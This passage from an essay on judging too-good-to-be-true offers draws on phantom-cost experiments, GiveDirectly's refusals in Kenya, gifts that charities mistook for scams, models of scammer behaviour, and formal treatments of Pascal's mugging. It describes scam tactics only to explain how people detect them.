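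Vonasch writes that this looks irrational from a purely economic perspective, because a cookie plus money is better than a cookie. But refusing the offer can maximise expected value if the money is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a woman values a cookie at $1 and counts eating a contaminated one as a loss of $300. She should eat the free cookie if she thinks the chance of contamination is below about 0.3%. With $2 added, she gains $3 from a safe cookie, so she can tolerate a chance of about 1%. If the odd offer of money raises her estimate from 0.1% to 2%, she should accept the free cookie and refuse the paid one.

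In another experiment, participants imagined looking for work as truck drivers and were willing to take a job at the normal wage of $15 an hour. At $20 or $25, they expected harder work or more responsibility, but most thought the extra pay made up for it. At more than $900, most rejected the job because they imagined driving for the mob, smuggling drugs or carrying radioactive waste. Iranians who considered a cleaning job showed the same pattern at lower wages. Young reports that people were slightly more likely to take a job when the pay rose to as much as double the normal wage.

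The researchers also asked people to choose between three flights. Two cost $235 and $275. When the third cost $205, most people chose it, but when it cost $15, hardly anyone did, because they imagined crashes and terrorists. When the researchers explained that the price was low because the seats were very uncomfortable, most people chose the $15 flight.

Giving a reason for a surprisingly good offer can make people less suspicious without making them better at spotting scams. An airline that skimps on maintenance can blame its low fares on uncomfortable seats, just as an honest airline can. Young points out that a spurious explanation might persuade people to accept a deal they should have suspected. Inheritance scams, for example, use a dead relative to explain why a stranger wants to give away millions. If scammers give reasons as often as honest offerers do, listening to reasons changes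 only an agent's bias, meaning how readily she accepts offers in general.

Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem ‘Too Good to Be True’* reports that people who scored high on measures of distrust imagined more phantom costs, which suggests a stronger bias towards refusing. We can't tell from this whether distrustful people are also better at recognising bad offers, because the employers and airlines were hypothetical and suspicions about them couldn't be checked. Only one of the ten experiments, the one on campus, made people a real offer.

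### When the offerer is a robot

Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck repeated the cookie experiment at the University of Canterbury with a man and with Nao, a 58-centimetre robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. They estimate from a statistical model that 65% of people took the man's cookie when it was free and 24% took it when he offered $2 with it. For the robot, the rates were 61% and 30%. Twelve people ate the cookie but left the coin. They can't have been very worried about poison, so perhaps they wanted to avoid a debt.

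Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, instead asked 664 Americans to imagine that a man or one of five robots called out to them in an unfamiliar street and showed them a free parking spot. In half of the versions, the man or robot also promised $10 to anyone who parked there. Average suspicion on a seven-point scale was 3.10 without the money and 4.55 with it. People were more suspicious of the man than of any robot, but the money increased suspicion of all six.

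The $10 reduced acceptance by about 17 percentage points. The researchers estimate that suspicion lowered it by 28 points and that the money otherwise raised it by 11. The overall fall is more certain than this breakdown, because participants rated their suspicions after deciding whether to park, and some may have exaggerated them to justify a refusal.

A reason also has to be plausible coming from whoever gives it. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) had 292 people read the cookie story and rate how plausible it was that the offerer had just eaten cookies with friends. The average rating was 5.45 out of 7 when the offerer was a man and 2.75 when it was a robot. People who found the story more plausible were less suspicious and more likely to accept. However, the study didn't vary the explanation, so trusting people may be more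 likely both to believe stories and to accept cookies.

Very generous offers don't always backfire. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 855 people imagined buying a used car worth about $30,000 for either $29,900 or $5,000. The lower price made people more suspicious but also more willing to buy. The acceptance rule can explain why. If a bad car is worthless, a buyer at $29,900 risks that sum to gain $100, so she has to be 99.7% sure that the car is good. At $5,000 she stands to gain $25,000 and needs only a one in six chance that the car is good, so she can be much more suspicious and still be right to buy.

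### The refusals in Homa Bay

The charity GiveDirectly gives poor households about $1,000 each, with no conditions. According to GiveDirectly's *Refusals in Kenya* (2016), fewer than 5% of eligible recipients had refused in Siaya, the Kenyan county where it first worked, and fewer than 4% in Uganda and Rwanda. In July 2015 it began working in Homa Bay, another Kenyan county. There and in neighbouring areas, roughly 45% of households refused.

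GiveDirectly attributes the refusals to disbelief. People struggled to believe that a new organisation would give them about a year's salary for nothing, and some turned to rumours about cults and devil worship to explain the money. People who accepted had similar doubts. In GiveDirectly's *In their own words* (2015), a recipient called Helen says she first asked whether the money was a loan. Her husband, Kevin, had heard on the radio about devil worshippers who gave people money and later demanded a child or a wife as a sacrifice, so he told her to make thorough inquiries. Two other recipients became more confident only after GiveDirectly brought the mobile phones on which they would receive the money.

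GiveDirectly didn't ask for a fee, so the stake *c* was whatever a household feared it might lose. If a family thought that losing a child would be 10,000 times as bad as the grant was good, it should have accepted only if the chance of the rumour being true was below about 1 in 10,000. In this reversed form of Pascal's mugging, an enormous imagined loss can make refusing look right at almost any probability, and someone who spreads rumours can exaggerate the loss as easily as a mugger can exaggerate the reward. Some of the rumours may have come from a person with something to gain. A former GiveDirectly officer told the anthropologist Mario Schmidt that a local politician had started spreading stories about the programme after trying and failing to become its public face.

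In *The gift of free money*, Schmidt (2022) explains the refusals differently. He draws on fifteen long interviews around Kaleko, a market town in Homa Bay County, and on repeated visits over ten years. He argues that people there expect money to come through some relationship. They might earn it, get it from relatives, or receive it from a politician who wants loyalty in return. GiveDirectly's money came from donors they didn't know, for no stated purpose, so people worked out for themselves what the relationship must be. Some called it blood money and expected to learn later what they would have to give in return. Others thought the donors were testing them and would bring more if they spent it well. Others believed that Barack Obama, whose father was a Luo from Siaya, had arranged it to make up for political injustices against the Luo.

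One man told Schmidt that his father and his church leaders had taught him not to take anything for free. He also turned down the 500 shillings, about $5, that Schmidt offered to thank him for the interview. Schmidt thinks he wanted to avoid being drawn into any relationship. He may have been certain that GiveDirectly would pay and still not have wanted the money. In that case, *B* was negative for him, and he was right to refuse by his own standards.

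People also turn down money they have no particular reason to distrust. The economics paper *Leaving Money on the Table* (2025) reports a survey in which participants could choose a guaranteed gift card, a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 card, or no payment. Almost 20% chose no payment, which the paper interprets as a sign that money didn't motivate them much.

The blood-money stories are harder to classify. A family that refused because it believed the stories made a detection error, since it was wrong about the terms of the offer. But Schmidt thinks the stories also reflect a long-standing local view that some kinds of money damage relationships, and he objects to treating the refusals as a technical problem to fix.

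GiveDirectly's outreach suggests that disbelief explains many of the refusals. The charity went on the radio, enlisted local opinion leaders and publicised testimonials from past recipients. In parts of Nyando subcounty, refusals fell from 80% to 20% within two months. People's principles about accepting gifts probably don't change that quickly, although support from respected neighbours might have made the money more acceptable as well as more believable. In another subcounty, Rachuonyo East, refusals stayed at around 40% for weeks. The charity evaluator GiveWell reports that in early 2017, 22% of Kenyan households still refused GiveDirectly's census, the first step of enrolment, compared with 0.3% in Uganda.

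These figures don't measure how well people in Homa Bay recognise fraud, since GiveDirectly's offers were all genuine. Suppose people in Homa Bay and Siaya both had a *d*′ of 1.9, as in the earlier example. If people in Homa Bay refused 45% of genuine offers, they would also refuse about 96% of scams. If people in Siaya refused 5% of genuine offers, they would refuse only about 60% of scams. The extra caution in Homa Bay could be worthwhile if enough fraudsters visit, but GiveDirectly's records contain no information about them.

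### Large gifts that charities took for fraud

Organisations also mistake genuine gifts for scams. The billionaire MacKenzie Scott has given money to many charities that never applied for it and learned of the gift from an unexpected email or phone call. A reporter who had spoken to some of them told the radio station KUOW that many thought it was a scam. An employee at Access to Capital for Entrepreneurs, a non-profit lender in Georgia, took the notice of a $10 million gift for spam or phishing (Lake, 2024). The head of a small health centre in Cincinnati reacted the same way to an email about $2.2 million, roughly what the centre would otherwise raise from donations in a decade (Fortune, 2023).

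Paul Martinez, who runs the Boys & Girls Clubs of Northeast Florida, twice deleted emails offering a $6.8 million grant. Jax Daily Record's *Group twice ignored notice of $6.8 million gift* reports that he gets about 200 emails a day, which helps explain why he deleted these on sight. But a genuine gift has no advance fee, so the main costs of replying are staff time and the risk of giving information to a thief. If those came to $100, he should have replied as long as the chance of the offer being genuine was above 1 in 68,000.

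Other charities were suspicious but didn't refuse. The head of Arkansas Foodbank told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that she first thought Scott's email was a scam, but she followed it up. A United Way charity set up a new bank account, which held $5 million two or three weeks later, according to the Worcester Business Journal. A separate account would also have limited what a thief could take.

Newspapers can report a mistaken refusal only if the charity later discovers it, so there may be many more than the stories suggest. The stories also leave out the scams that the same caution prevented, because deleting a fraudulent email isn't news. Martinez nearly missed $6.8 million by deleting emails that looked like spam, but the same habit may have protected his organisation from fraud for years.

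Danielle Churchill made the opposite mistake. According to the NZ Herald, she had tried crowdfunding and raised only a tiny fraction of what she needed. Then an impostor posing as Scott emailed her to say that she qualified for a grant. She searched online for Scott's name and the word "scam" and found articles about real gifts that charities had mistaken for scams, but no warnings. The articles were true, but they could help an impostor as much as Scott, so they were weak evidence that the email was genuine. One useful clue in them was that Scott had written to non-profit groups, while Churchill was a private individual.

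## Tests that separate genuine offers from manipulative ones

A test is more informative the more likely genuine offerers are to pass it compared with liars. Suppose an agent asks for a document that 90% of genuine offerers can produce and only 10% of liars can. If the offerer produces it, the odds that he is genuine go up ninefold, and if he doesn't, they fall by the same factor. If every genuine offerer and half of the liars could produce the document, producing it would only double the odds, but failing to produce it would prove that he is a liar.

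These percentages change once liars learn what people check. A liar will meet any requirement if he expects to gain more than he gives up by meeting it, so a good test asks for something that would be hard or impossible for him to provide even if he knew about the test in advance.

### Why mass scams look like scams

Public advice about fraud often concentrates on surface cues, such as bad spelling, an odd email address or a far-fetched story. Scammers could easily remove these, so it is puzzling that so many don't. Cormac Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) reports that 51% of the emails on a website that catalogues scam emails mentioned Nigeria, which many people associate with such scams, and another 34% mentioned other West African countries.

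In Herley's model, a fraction *d* of the population is "viable", meaning that they would end up paying. The scammer makes a net gain *G* from each viable person he pursues and wastes an effort worth *C* on each of the others. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*).

This is the agent's rule for accepting a doubtful offer, with the scammer's gains and costs in place of hers.

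When pursuing everybody would lose money, the scammer has to pick his targets. Herley supposes that the scammer scores each person on how promising they look and pursues those above a cut-off. In one example, a viable person outscores a non-viable one 90% of the time and *G* is nine times *C*. If one person in ten is viable, the scammer does best by pursuing 81.8% of the viable people and 18.2% of the others. If only one in a hundred is viable, he does best by pursuing about 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of the others. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number he finds about 24-fold.

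Sending an email costs a scammer almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply is expensive. Suppose each fruitless correspondence costs him $20 and each victim brings in $2,000. A believable email gets 10,000 replies, 80 of them from people who will pay. He makes $160,000 from those 80 and loses $198,400 on everyone else. An outlandish email gets 500 replies, 50 of them from people who will pay, so he makes $100,000 and loses only $9,000. The outlandish email is better for him because sceptics recognise the scam and don't reply.

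Herley argues mainly from a model, and novice scammers may copy the stock story because doing so takes little effort. But if Herley is even partly right, mass scams are easy to spot because the scammers don't mind if most people spot them.

A scammer who has chosen his target in advance has no such reason to look ridiculous. *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* describes Nigerian scams as increasingly targeted, which makes them believable to more people. Herley's model also implies that if *C* fell to zero, a scammer would have no reason to put anyone off.

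*International Students and Scams* (2025) gives examples of how surface cues fail. One student trusted someone because of a label that read "This is a verified lister". Another, who owed a real toll, clicked the link in a scam message about one. A third reported every message as junk and worried about losing the genuine ones. Bad spelling is still decent evidence of a scam, but its absence does little to show that an offer is honest.

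### Tests of how the offer works

An agent can learn more by asking to change the terms of the offer. When somebody wants $100 to release $5 million, she can ask him to take the $100 out of the $5 million. Someone who controls the money can usually agree at almost no cost. A scammer who doesn't have it will probably answer that the law requires payment in advance. He may also send a forged cheque for $5,000 and ask her to wire back $1,000 in fees. Her bank credits the cheque, discovers the forgery weeks later and takes back the $5,000, so she loses the $1,000 she wired. Honest offerers can also fail the test. Universities, for example, charge applicants in advance because they have to read the applications of people they reject.

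Escrow, in which a third party holds the stake until the reward arrives, removes the scammer's reason for making the offer. In the two-move game described earlier, he gained *c* by taking the money and delivering nothing. With escrow, the agent gets her stake back if he doesn't deliver, so her expected value changes from *pY* − *c* to *p*(*Y* − *c*) − *f*, where *f* is the escrow fee. If the promised reward is $5,000, the stake is $100 and *p* is 1%, she loses $50 on average by paying directly but gains $39 by using an escrow service that charges $10. She should choose the escrow company herself, because the scammer's best reply is to recommend one that he secretly runs.

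She might also ask for a small demonstration. Bostrom's Pascal could have asked for one extra happy day before he gave up his wallet. A real Operator of the Seventh Dimension could easily have supplied it, so a refusal would have been evidence against the mugger's claim. In *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a LessWrong discussion of Szabo's views, one participant made a similar point about psychics who believe in their own powers but avoid any reliable test of them.

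A demonstration shows that someone can deliver, but not that he will deliver again once he has the stake. Investment fraudsters exploit this by letting customers withdraw a small profit early. If a $50 payout persuades one customer in ten to deposit $5,000, each payout brings in $500 on average. A demonstration is therefore good evidence of honesty only if it costs the offerer more than he could expect to steal afterwards. Fraudsters also start with harmless requests and gradually make larger ones, a "foot in the door" technique that *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) lists among the common tactics of scammers in India.

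For the most extreme claims, even an astonishing demonstration may not be enough. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. An agent who had given his story a probability below one in a googolplex would apparently still have to disbelieve him.

### Signals that liars can't afford

The economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market shows when an expensive signal works. An able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Education makes nobody more productive in this model, but each unit costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker only 1/2, perhaps because he finds studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. An able worker gets the education because he spends 0.75 to gain 1, while a less able worker doesn't because he would spend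 1.5 for the same gain. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also separate them.

The signal works because one kind of worker finds it harder to send than the other does. A smart office or an expensive website costs an honest firm and a fraudulent one about the same, so neither is strong evidence of honesty if fraud pays well. In *Nick Szabo's blog* (2005), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Szabo lists "unforgeable costliness" among the patterns that have long let suspicious strangers deal with each other.

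A deposit would be a better signal. The offerer could leave money with a bank, to be paid to the agent if he doesn't deliver. An honest offerer would get it back and lose only the interest. The agent also has to know how many other people have been promised the same deposit, because a liar who asks for $100 could show one $500 deposit to 100 people and collect $10,000.

Another participant in the discussion of Szabo's views put the burden of proof on the offerer. The participant argued that we should treat someone who makes grand promises like everyone else who makes them until he does something most of them can't. Likewise, we shouldn't assume a stranger has an IQ above 150 until he passes a test that very few others would pass.

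### Asking "why me?" and asking for time

A stranger with a fortune to give away could offer it to almost anyone, so an agent should ask why he chose her. A good answer is one she can check without his help and that wouldn't apply equally well to a million other people. The experiments on phantom costs suggested that people relax when they hear a reason, but scammers can easily invent one.

In Pascal's mugging, the agent can ask why a mugger who can save a googolplex lives needs her five dollars. He may have an answer, such as a rule of his universe that forbids him to act unless somebody pays, but she can't check it.

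Most honest offerers lose very little if the agent asks for a week to think. The head of the Boys & Girls Clubs deleted two emails about a $6.8 million grant and still got another chance. A scammer has more to lose, because the agent may use the week to consult sensible family or friends, and Herley notes that nobody who does so will pursue the offer. This is presumably why scammers insist on urgency and secrecy. Some honest offers do expire quickly, as cheap flights do, so a deadline is weaker evidence of a scam than a demand for secrecy. The agent also has to choose her own advisers, because scammers will supply lawyers and satisfied customers.

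Several tests together are more informative than one, but perhaps by less than she would expect. Suppose one offer in 10,000 is genuine, and she uses three tests, each passed by 90% of genuine offers and 10% of scams. If the results are independent, a scam has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing all three, and an offer that passes them all has about a 1-in-15 chance of being genuine. But a scammer who has built a fake escrow site has probably also prepared a reason and a friendly lawyer. If the same scams pass all three tests, the chance that a passing offer is genuine falls to about 1 in 1,400.

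### Long odds and poor evidence

So far we have assumed that the agent knows roughly how many offers are genuine. Szabo, a computer scientist, coined the phrase "Pascal's scams" in 2012 for cases where nobody knows this. He meant movements and belief systems that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Someone with a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, who doesn't mind risk or delay, should be willing to spend almost $1 million on it. Szabo accepts this for a lottery with known odds, but he argues that in ordinary life a low probability nearly always means the evidence is poor.

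Szabo sees three problems with acting on such a probability. First, people usually can't tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, so a little more evidence could change the estimate enormously. Second, they are unsure of the consequences. They may notice only the good ones, and their efforts to reach a utopia could produce the opposite. Third, believers can't propose an affordable experiment that would greatly lower the probability of their claim, or they can run one only after the decision is due. Szabo advises people who can neither gather better information nor suggest such an experiment to stop daydreaming and study what has actually happened.

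The first of these problems doesn't justify refusing on its own. Suppose an agent thinks the true chance of winning $1 billion is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Her overall probability is about 1 in 2,000, so the expected value is still about $500,000. Szabo says that new evidence is as likely to multiply a poorly supported probability by some factor as to divide it by the same factor, but adds that human imagination and bias make a decrease more likely. A decrease must be more likely for anyone whose estimate is sound. If the evidence will either multiply her probability by ten or divide it by ten, she should expect the increase only one time in eleven. If she thought the two equally likely, her estimate should already be about five times higher.

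When evidence is poor, people can also mistake a high probability for a low one. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* agrees that anyone who plans his life around 1-in-10,000 chances is almost certainly doomed in practice, unless he has underestimated the chances. It gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard trying to persuade Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Fermi called them a remote possibility, but when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Physicists could test the possibility by measuring whether uranium gave off neutrons when it split, and they soon did.

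Szabo had in mind, among others, people who worried about advanced artificial intelligence. One participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that the charity in question considered the risks quite probable. Another pointed out that physics gives positive grounds for dismissing perpetual motion machines, whereas nobody had comparable grounds for thinking that work on safe AI must fail, since ignorance about whether it will work isn't evidence that it won't.

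Szabo's third problem seems the most serious. An agent with a fragile estimate should improve it before deciding if she can do so easily. If nobody can improve it, she has only her original estimate, which somebody who wants her money may have influenced.

### When a check is worth buying

A check is worth buying if it costs less than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. Suppose an offer requires a $100 stake and promises a $1,000 reward, and an agent thinks there is a 5% chance that it is genuine. Paying without a check would lose her $50 on average, so she would refuse. Now suppose she can buy a perfect check for $20. She would then pay the stake only if the offer was genuine, which gives her a 5% chance of gaining $900. That chance is worth $45, so after paying for the check she is $25 ahead on average.

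A less reliable check can still be worthwhile. Suppose 90% of genuine offers and 10% of scams pass it. On average, she then gains $40.50 from genuine offers that pass and loses $9.50 on scams that pass, so she is $11 ahead after paying $20 for the check.

If she had started out either more or less confident, the check might not be worth $20. The table shows when she should buy it.

| How reliable the check is | Worth $20 if the chance that the offer is genuine is between |
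|---|---|
| All genuine offers and no scams pass | 2.2% and 80% |
| 90% of genuine offers and 10% of scams pass | 3.7% and 39% |
| All genuine offers and half of scams pass | 7.4% and 60% |

Below each range she should refuse without checking, and above it she should pay without checking. A check that genuine offers and scams pass equally often is worthless, because the result should never change her decision. She should also make sure the $20 doesn't go to an associate of the offerer. Herley mentions "fraud funds recovery" scams, which target people who have already fallen for a Nigerian scam.

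A large enough promise makes nearly any check seem worth buying. If *p* is the probability that the offer is genuine, *Y* is the promised reward and *c* is the price of accepting, a perfect $20 check is worth buying whenever *p* is greater than 20/(*Y* − *c*). For a promised reward of $1 trillion, that is about one in 50 billion. For a googolplex lives, almost any probability would justify spending $20, or even $20,000. The check is then itself a Pascalian offer, with its price as the stake.

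A recipient who checks the offer and finds nothing in the mugger's favour may still have reason to check again. Suppose the check is imperfect and lowers her probability that the offer is genuine to a thousandth of what it was. If the promised reward has no upper limit, the mugger can promise a thousand times as much, and a second check then looks as valuable as the first. She could spend everything she has on investigators without giving the mugger any money. To know when to stop checking, she needs either a limit on how much a reward can be worth to her or a probability that falls fast enough as the promised reward grows.

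### Hardy and the letter from Madras

Sometimes the offer itself contains the evidence, and checking it takes only an evening. On about 31 January 1913, according to Wolfram's *Who Was Ramanujan?*, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras. It contained pages of theorems and hardly any proofs. Two other English mathematicians had reportedly returned Ramanujan's work without comment, and Hardy is said to have thought at first that Ramanujan was a fraud.

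Hardy later described how he judged the theorems. Some were already known, and a fraud could have copied those from a book. He proved some of the formulas for integrals himself, though with more trouble than he expected. Others were unlike anything he had seen, and he decided that these must be true, since otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He also considered whether the writer might be dishonest, and concluded that great mathematicians are more common than frauds with that much skill.

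That last step compares two small probabilities. It is very improbable that an unknown clerk is a mathematical genius, but even less probable that an unknown genius would write fake theorems for strangers. Hardly any liar could have passed the test, because writing such formulas takes the ability that Ramanujan claimed in his letter. The theorems Hardy couldn't prove were therefore stronger evidence than the ones he recognised. They didn't guarantee that all of Ramanujan's claims were right, and some of those about prime numbers later turned out to be false.

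Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, gets a steady trickle of messages that make bold, poorly supported claims about primes, relativity and other subjects. He puts off reading them but tries to skim them eventually, largely because he remembers Ramanujan. Skimming takes little time, and it suits mathematics because a reader can often recognise a good result that he could never have found himself. It doesn't work for an email promising an inheritance from a dead relative, because even a close reading of the text can't show that the money exists.

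### What training changes

People who learn about scams may become better at telling them from genuine offers, or they may just refuse more of everything. Both changes would increase the number of scams they catch, so an experiment also has to include genuine messages and measure sensitivity (*d*′) and bias separately, in the terms of signal detection. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, for example, followed 72 employees of the MITRE Corporation for a year after training and counted how often they reported harmless networking messages as well as malicious ones.

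Some evidence suggests that people mostly learn to refuse. *Re-examining the bad news game* concerns an online game that teaches players to recognise fake news. It concludes that the game often makes players more likely to call headlines fake but doesn't usually make them better at telling true from false. It cites two recent studies that found an improvement, but describes the effects as negligible. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, a study of phishing emails, people who knew more about cybersecurity caught more phishing but were not significantly better at telling it from genuine email (measured by *d*′). Participants were fairly similar in *d*′ and differed much more in how suspicious they had to be before calling an email phishing. The study didn't train anyone, so it can't show the effect of training.

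In the ShieldUp! trial, Roy and colleagues randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to one of three groups. One group spent about fifteen minutes on a mobile game about scammers' tactics, another watched videos and read safety tips, and a third played Chrome's dinosaur game. Everyone judged five scams and five genuine scenarios before and after the activity. The scam-game players improved most at recognising scams, and the improvement was still there 21 days later. Immediately after the training, however, both trained groups were more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards and shopping discounts.

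That extra suspicion was gone after 21 days, which Roy and colleagues take as a sign that the training does no lasting harm to trust. If so, people first became both more sensitive and more biased towards refusing, and later kept only the sensitivity. But the researchers retested only the two trained groups, not the third, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery came from taking a similar test again. They also didn't calculate *d*′, so the size of the gain in sensitivity is uncertain.

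Training can improve sensitivity, at least in the related task of telling AI-generated images from real ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training raised analysts' *d*′ by 0.36. Their bias didn't change significantly, even though 50 of the 57 training images were AI-generated. If training on offers helped the agent in the earlier example as much, she could still refuse 95% of scams while refusing only about 27% of genuine offers, down from 40%. Offers may be harder to teach than images, because scammers can adapt them to each target.

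A person or program may also be able to recognise scams but still fall for them while busy with something else. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. When asked directly, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had previously deceived them. During the tasks, they stopped and reported a problem in only 75% of cases. Telling them in the user's request that some websites may be scams raised detection by 25 percentage points and lowered task completion on legitimate sites by only 3 points, so the warning evidently did more than make them refuse everything. It may have prompted them to use an ability they already had, though *ScamWorld* notes that the two experiments used different instructions.

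In a staged phone scam in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), 30 people who got one warning were slightly more suspicious than 30 who got none, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiment can't rule out a useful effect. The paper suggests that one warning may raise suspicion briefly but can't sustain it through a long, carefully planned conversation. If so, people who fall for advance-fee scams might need a reminder before each new fee.

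### Rewards that nobody can observe

All these tests become much weaker when nobody can see whether the reward arrives. Szabo's *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* lists two relevant properties of a contract. Observability means that the parties can see whether each has kept his promise, and verifiability means that they can prove it to an outsider such as a court. A promise to save 3↑↑↑3 people in another universe has neither property, whereas an inheritance has both, since a bank account shows whether the money arrived.

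An escrow company wouldn't know when to release the stake for such a promise, and a bank wouldn't know when to return the deposit. The mugger can't build a reputation either, because the people who paid him before don't know whether he kept his word. A demonstration might show that he has strange powers, but it wouldn't show that he will save anyone.

A donor to a distant charity usually can't see what her money does, but an auditor can visit on her behalf. No auditor can visit the mugger's other universe. An honest Matrix Lord and a dishonest one would both take the five dollars and leave, and the person who paid would see no difference afterwards.

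## Priors that shrink as the promise grows

When nobody can see whether a reward arrives, an agent has to judge the offer mostly by how probable the reward was beforehand. If she decides by expected value, she can refuse every unsupported promise only if that probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Several writers have argued, for different reasons, that it should fall that fast.

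### Naming the odds before the sum

In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) compares the mugging in Bostrom's alley to a simple game. Two players each name a number and the higher number wins, so neither wants to go first. In another version, the first player names *n*, the second names *m*, and the second wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. This is equivalent to the first game, because the second player wins whenever *m* is larger than *n*. In the alley, Pascal went first by giving odds of 1/*n*, and the mugger then promised *m*.

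Pascal could have asked how much the mugger was promising before giving any odds. Baumann thinks the chance of payment obviously depends on the size of the promise. He points out that Pascal had already said this about promises of livres, and that the mugger didn't object.

An example with money shows why Baumann is right. Suppose that for every person who could give away $1 billion there are 20,000 who could give away $1 million, and that liars are equally likely to promise either amount. The larger promise is then worth 1,000 times as much but is 20,000 times less likely to be genuine, so its expected return is only a twentieth as large.

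A prior that shrinks with the promise is harder to justify when the offer depends on magic. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Bostrom's mugger would use the same powers to deliver any reward, so Pascal's probability should depend on whether the man has those powers and not on how many happy days he promises. Baumann could reply that a very large number might be more typical of liars than of real wizards. But for *p* to fall as fast as 1/*Y*, a promise ten times larger would have to be ten times rarer among wizards, relative to liars, and there is no data on what wizards promise.

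Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue to see how Pascal would fare with a shrinking probability. He refuses to give a single figure, but he agrees to give a formula for the chance that the mugger can deliver *x* happy days:

1/(10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000)).

For a promise of one day, this probability is about one in a billion, and for large promises it falls almost in inverse proportion to *x*. Whatever the mugger promises, Pascal's expected return is less than a millionth of a day, so he keeps his wallet.

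The mugger then says that for any promise of *x* days, his Boss has arranged for 2ˣ more muggers to silently make Pascal the same promise. Pascal had guessed that the mugger would promise *x* days with probability 1/2ˣ, and the extra muggers cancel out that falling probability. Each very large promise now adds nearly a millionth of a day to the expected value of paying, and there are infinitely many such promises, so the total is infinite. Pascal gives the story about the Boss only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but an infinite total divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite.

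Pascal can repair his formula by replacing *x* with 2ˣ. The mugger admits that this works but asks what justifies the new formula, other than Pascal's wish to keep his wallet. Pascal has no answer, and the Boss could always invent something that grows faster than 2ˣ.

Hiller and Hasan also argue that the request itself is evidence against the mugger's claim, since a being with such powers would hardly need a wallet. That seems right, but it lowers the probability only by a fixed factor. If a wizard is a million times less likely than a crook to ask for a wallet, the mugger can offset this by promising a million times as much.

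### Karnofsky's adjustment

Experience with rough estimates gives a less arbitrary reason to doubt big promises. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky explains it in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He starts with a beer-ranking website that treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars, so a few good reviews barely move a beer's score away from the average. A beer with a single five-star review scores 3.78, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

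Karnofsky treats claims about the value of an action in the same way. The agent's experience gives her a prior for how much good an action does, which he takes to be a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (its spread) of 1. Somebody then gives her an estimate *X*, whose error has a standard deviation of *s*. She should average the two, weighting each by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, which gives an adjusted value of

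*X*/(1 + *s*²).

A mugger has nothing to back up his number, so the true value could easily be 0 or 2*X*. Karnofsky therefore sets *s* equal to *X*, and the adjusted value becomes *X*/(1 + *X*²). The table compares this with a cruder method, which assigns a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless and a 0.01% chance that it is true.

| Claimed value *X* | Karnofsky's adjusted value | Value after a 99.99% discount |
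|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The 99.99% discount sounds severe, but the mugger can overcome it by promising more. Under Karnofsky's adjustment, promising more makes the offer worse.

Karnofsky's example is a threat to harm people unless the agent pays $10. He thinks a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, which should carry more than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3. His formula produces this order if harming one person counts as one unit, with weights of 0.5, 0.01 and practically zero. However, the unit is the spread in the value of the agent's own actions, so for somebody whose decisions affect thousands of people, harming one person might count as only 0.01 units. The threat to one person would then get a weight of 0.01 and the threat to 100 people a weight of 0.5. The threat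 to one person gets more weight than the threat to 100 only if harming one person counts as more than 0.1 units.

Most of the protection comes from the assumption about error. If the mugger could convince the agent that his figure was accurate to within 1,000 units, however large it was, the adjusted value would be about a millionth of *X*, and he could win by raising *X*. To prevent this, the agent has to assume that *s*² grows at least as fast as *X*. That assumption is fair for a stranger who makes up numbers, but less obviously so for somebody who shows careful working.

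The adjustment prevents false acceptances very well. In principle, it also preserves estimates backed by good evidence, since an estimate of 10 with an error of only 0.1 becomes 9.9. But a bell curve thins out so fast that, on Karnofsky's prior, the chance that an action is worth 100 units or more is about 1 in 10²¹⁷⁴. Real evidence always carries some risk of fraud or error, perhaps one in a billion, so fraud or error would always be the more likely explanation. An agent who took the curve literally would refuse a genuine offer worth 100 units no matter who vouched for it.

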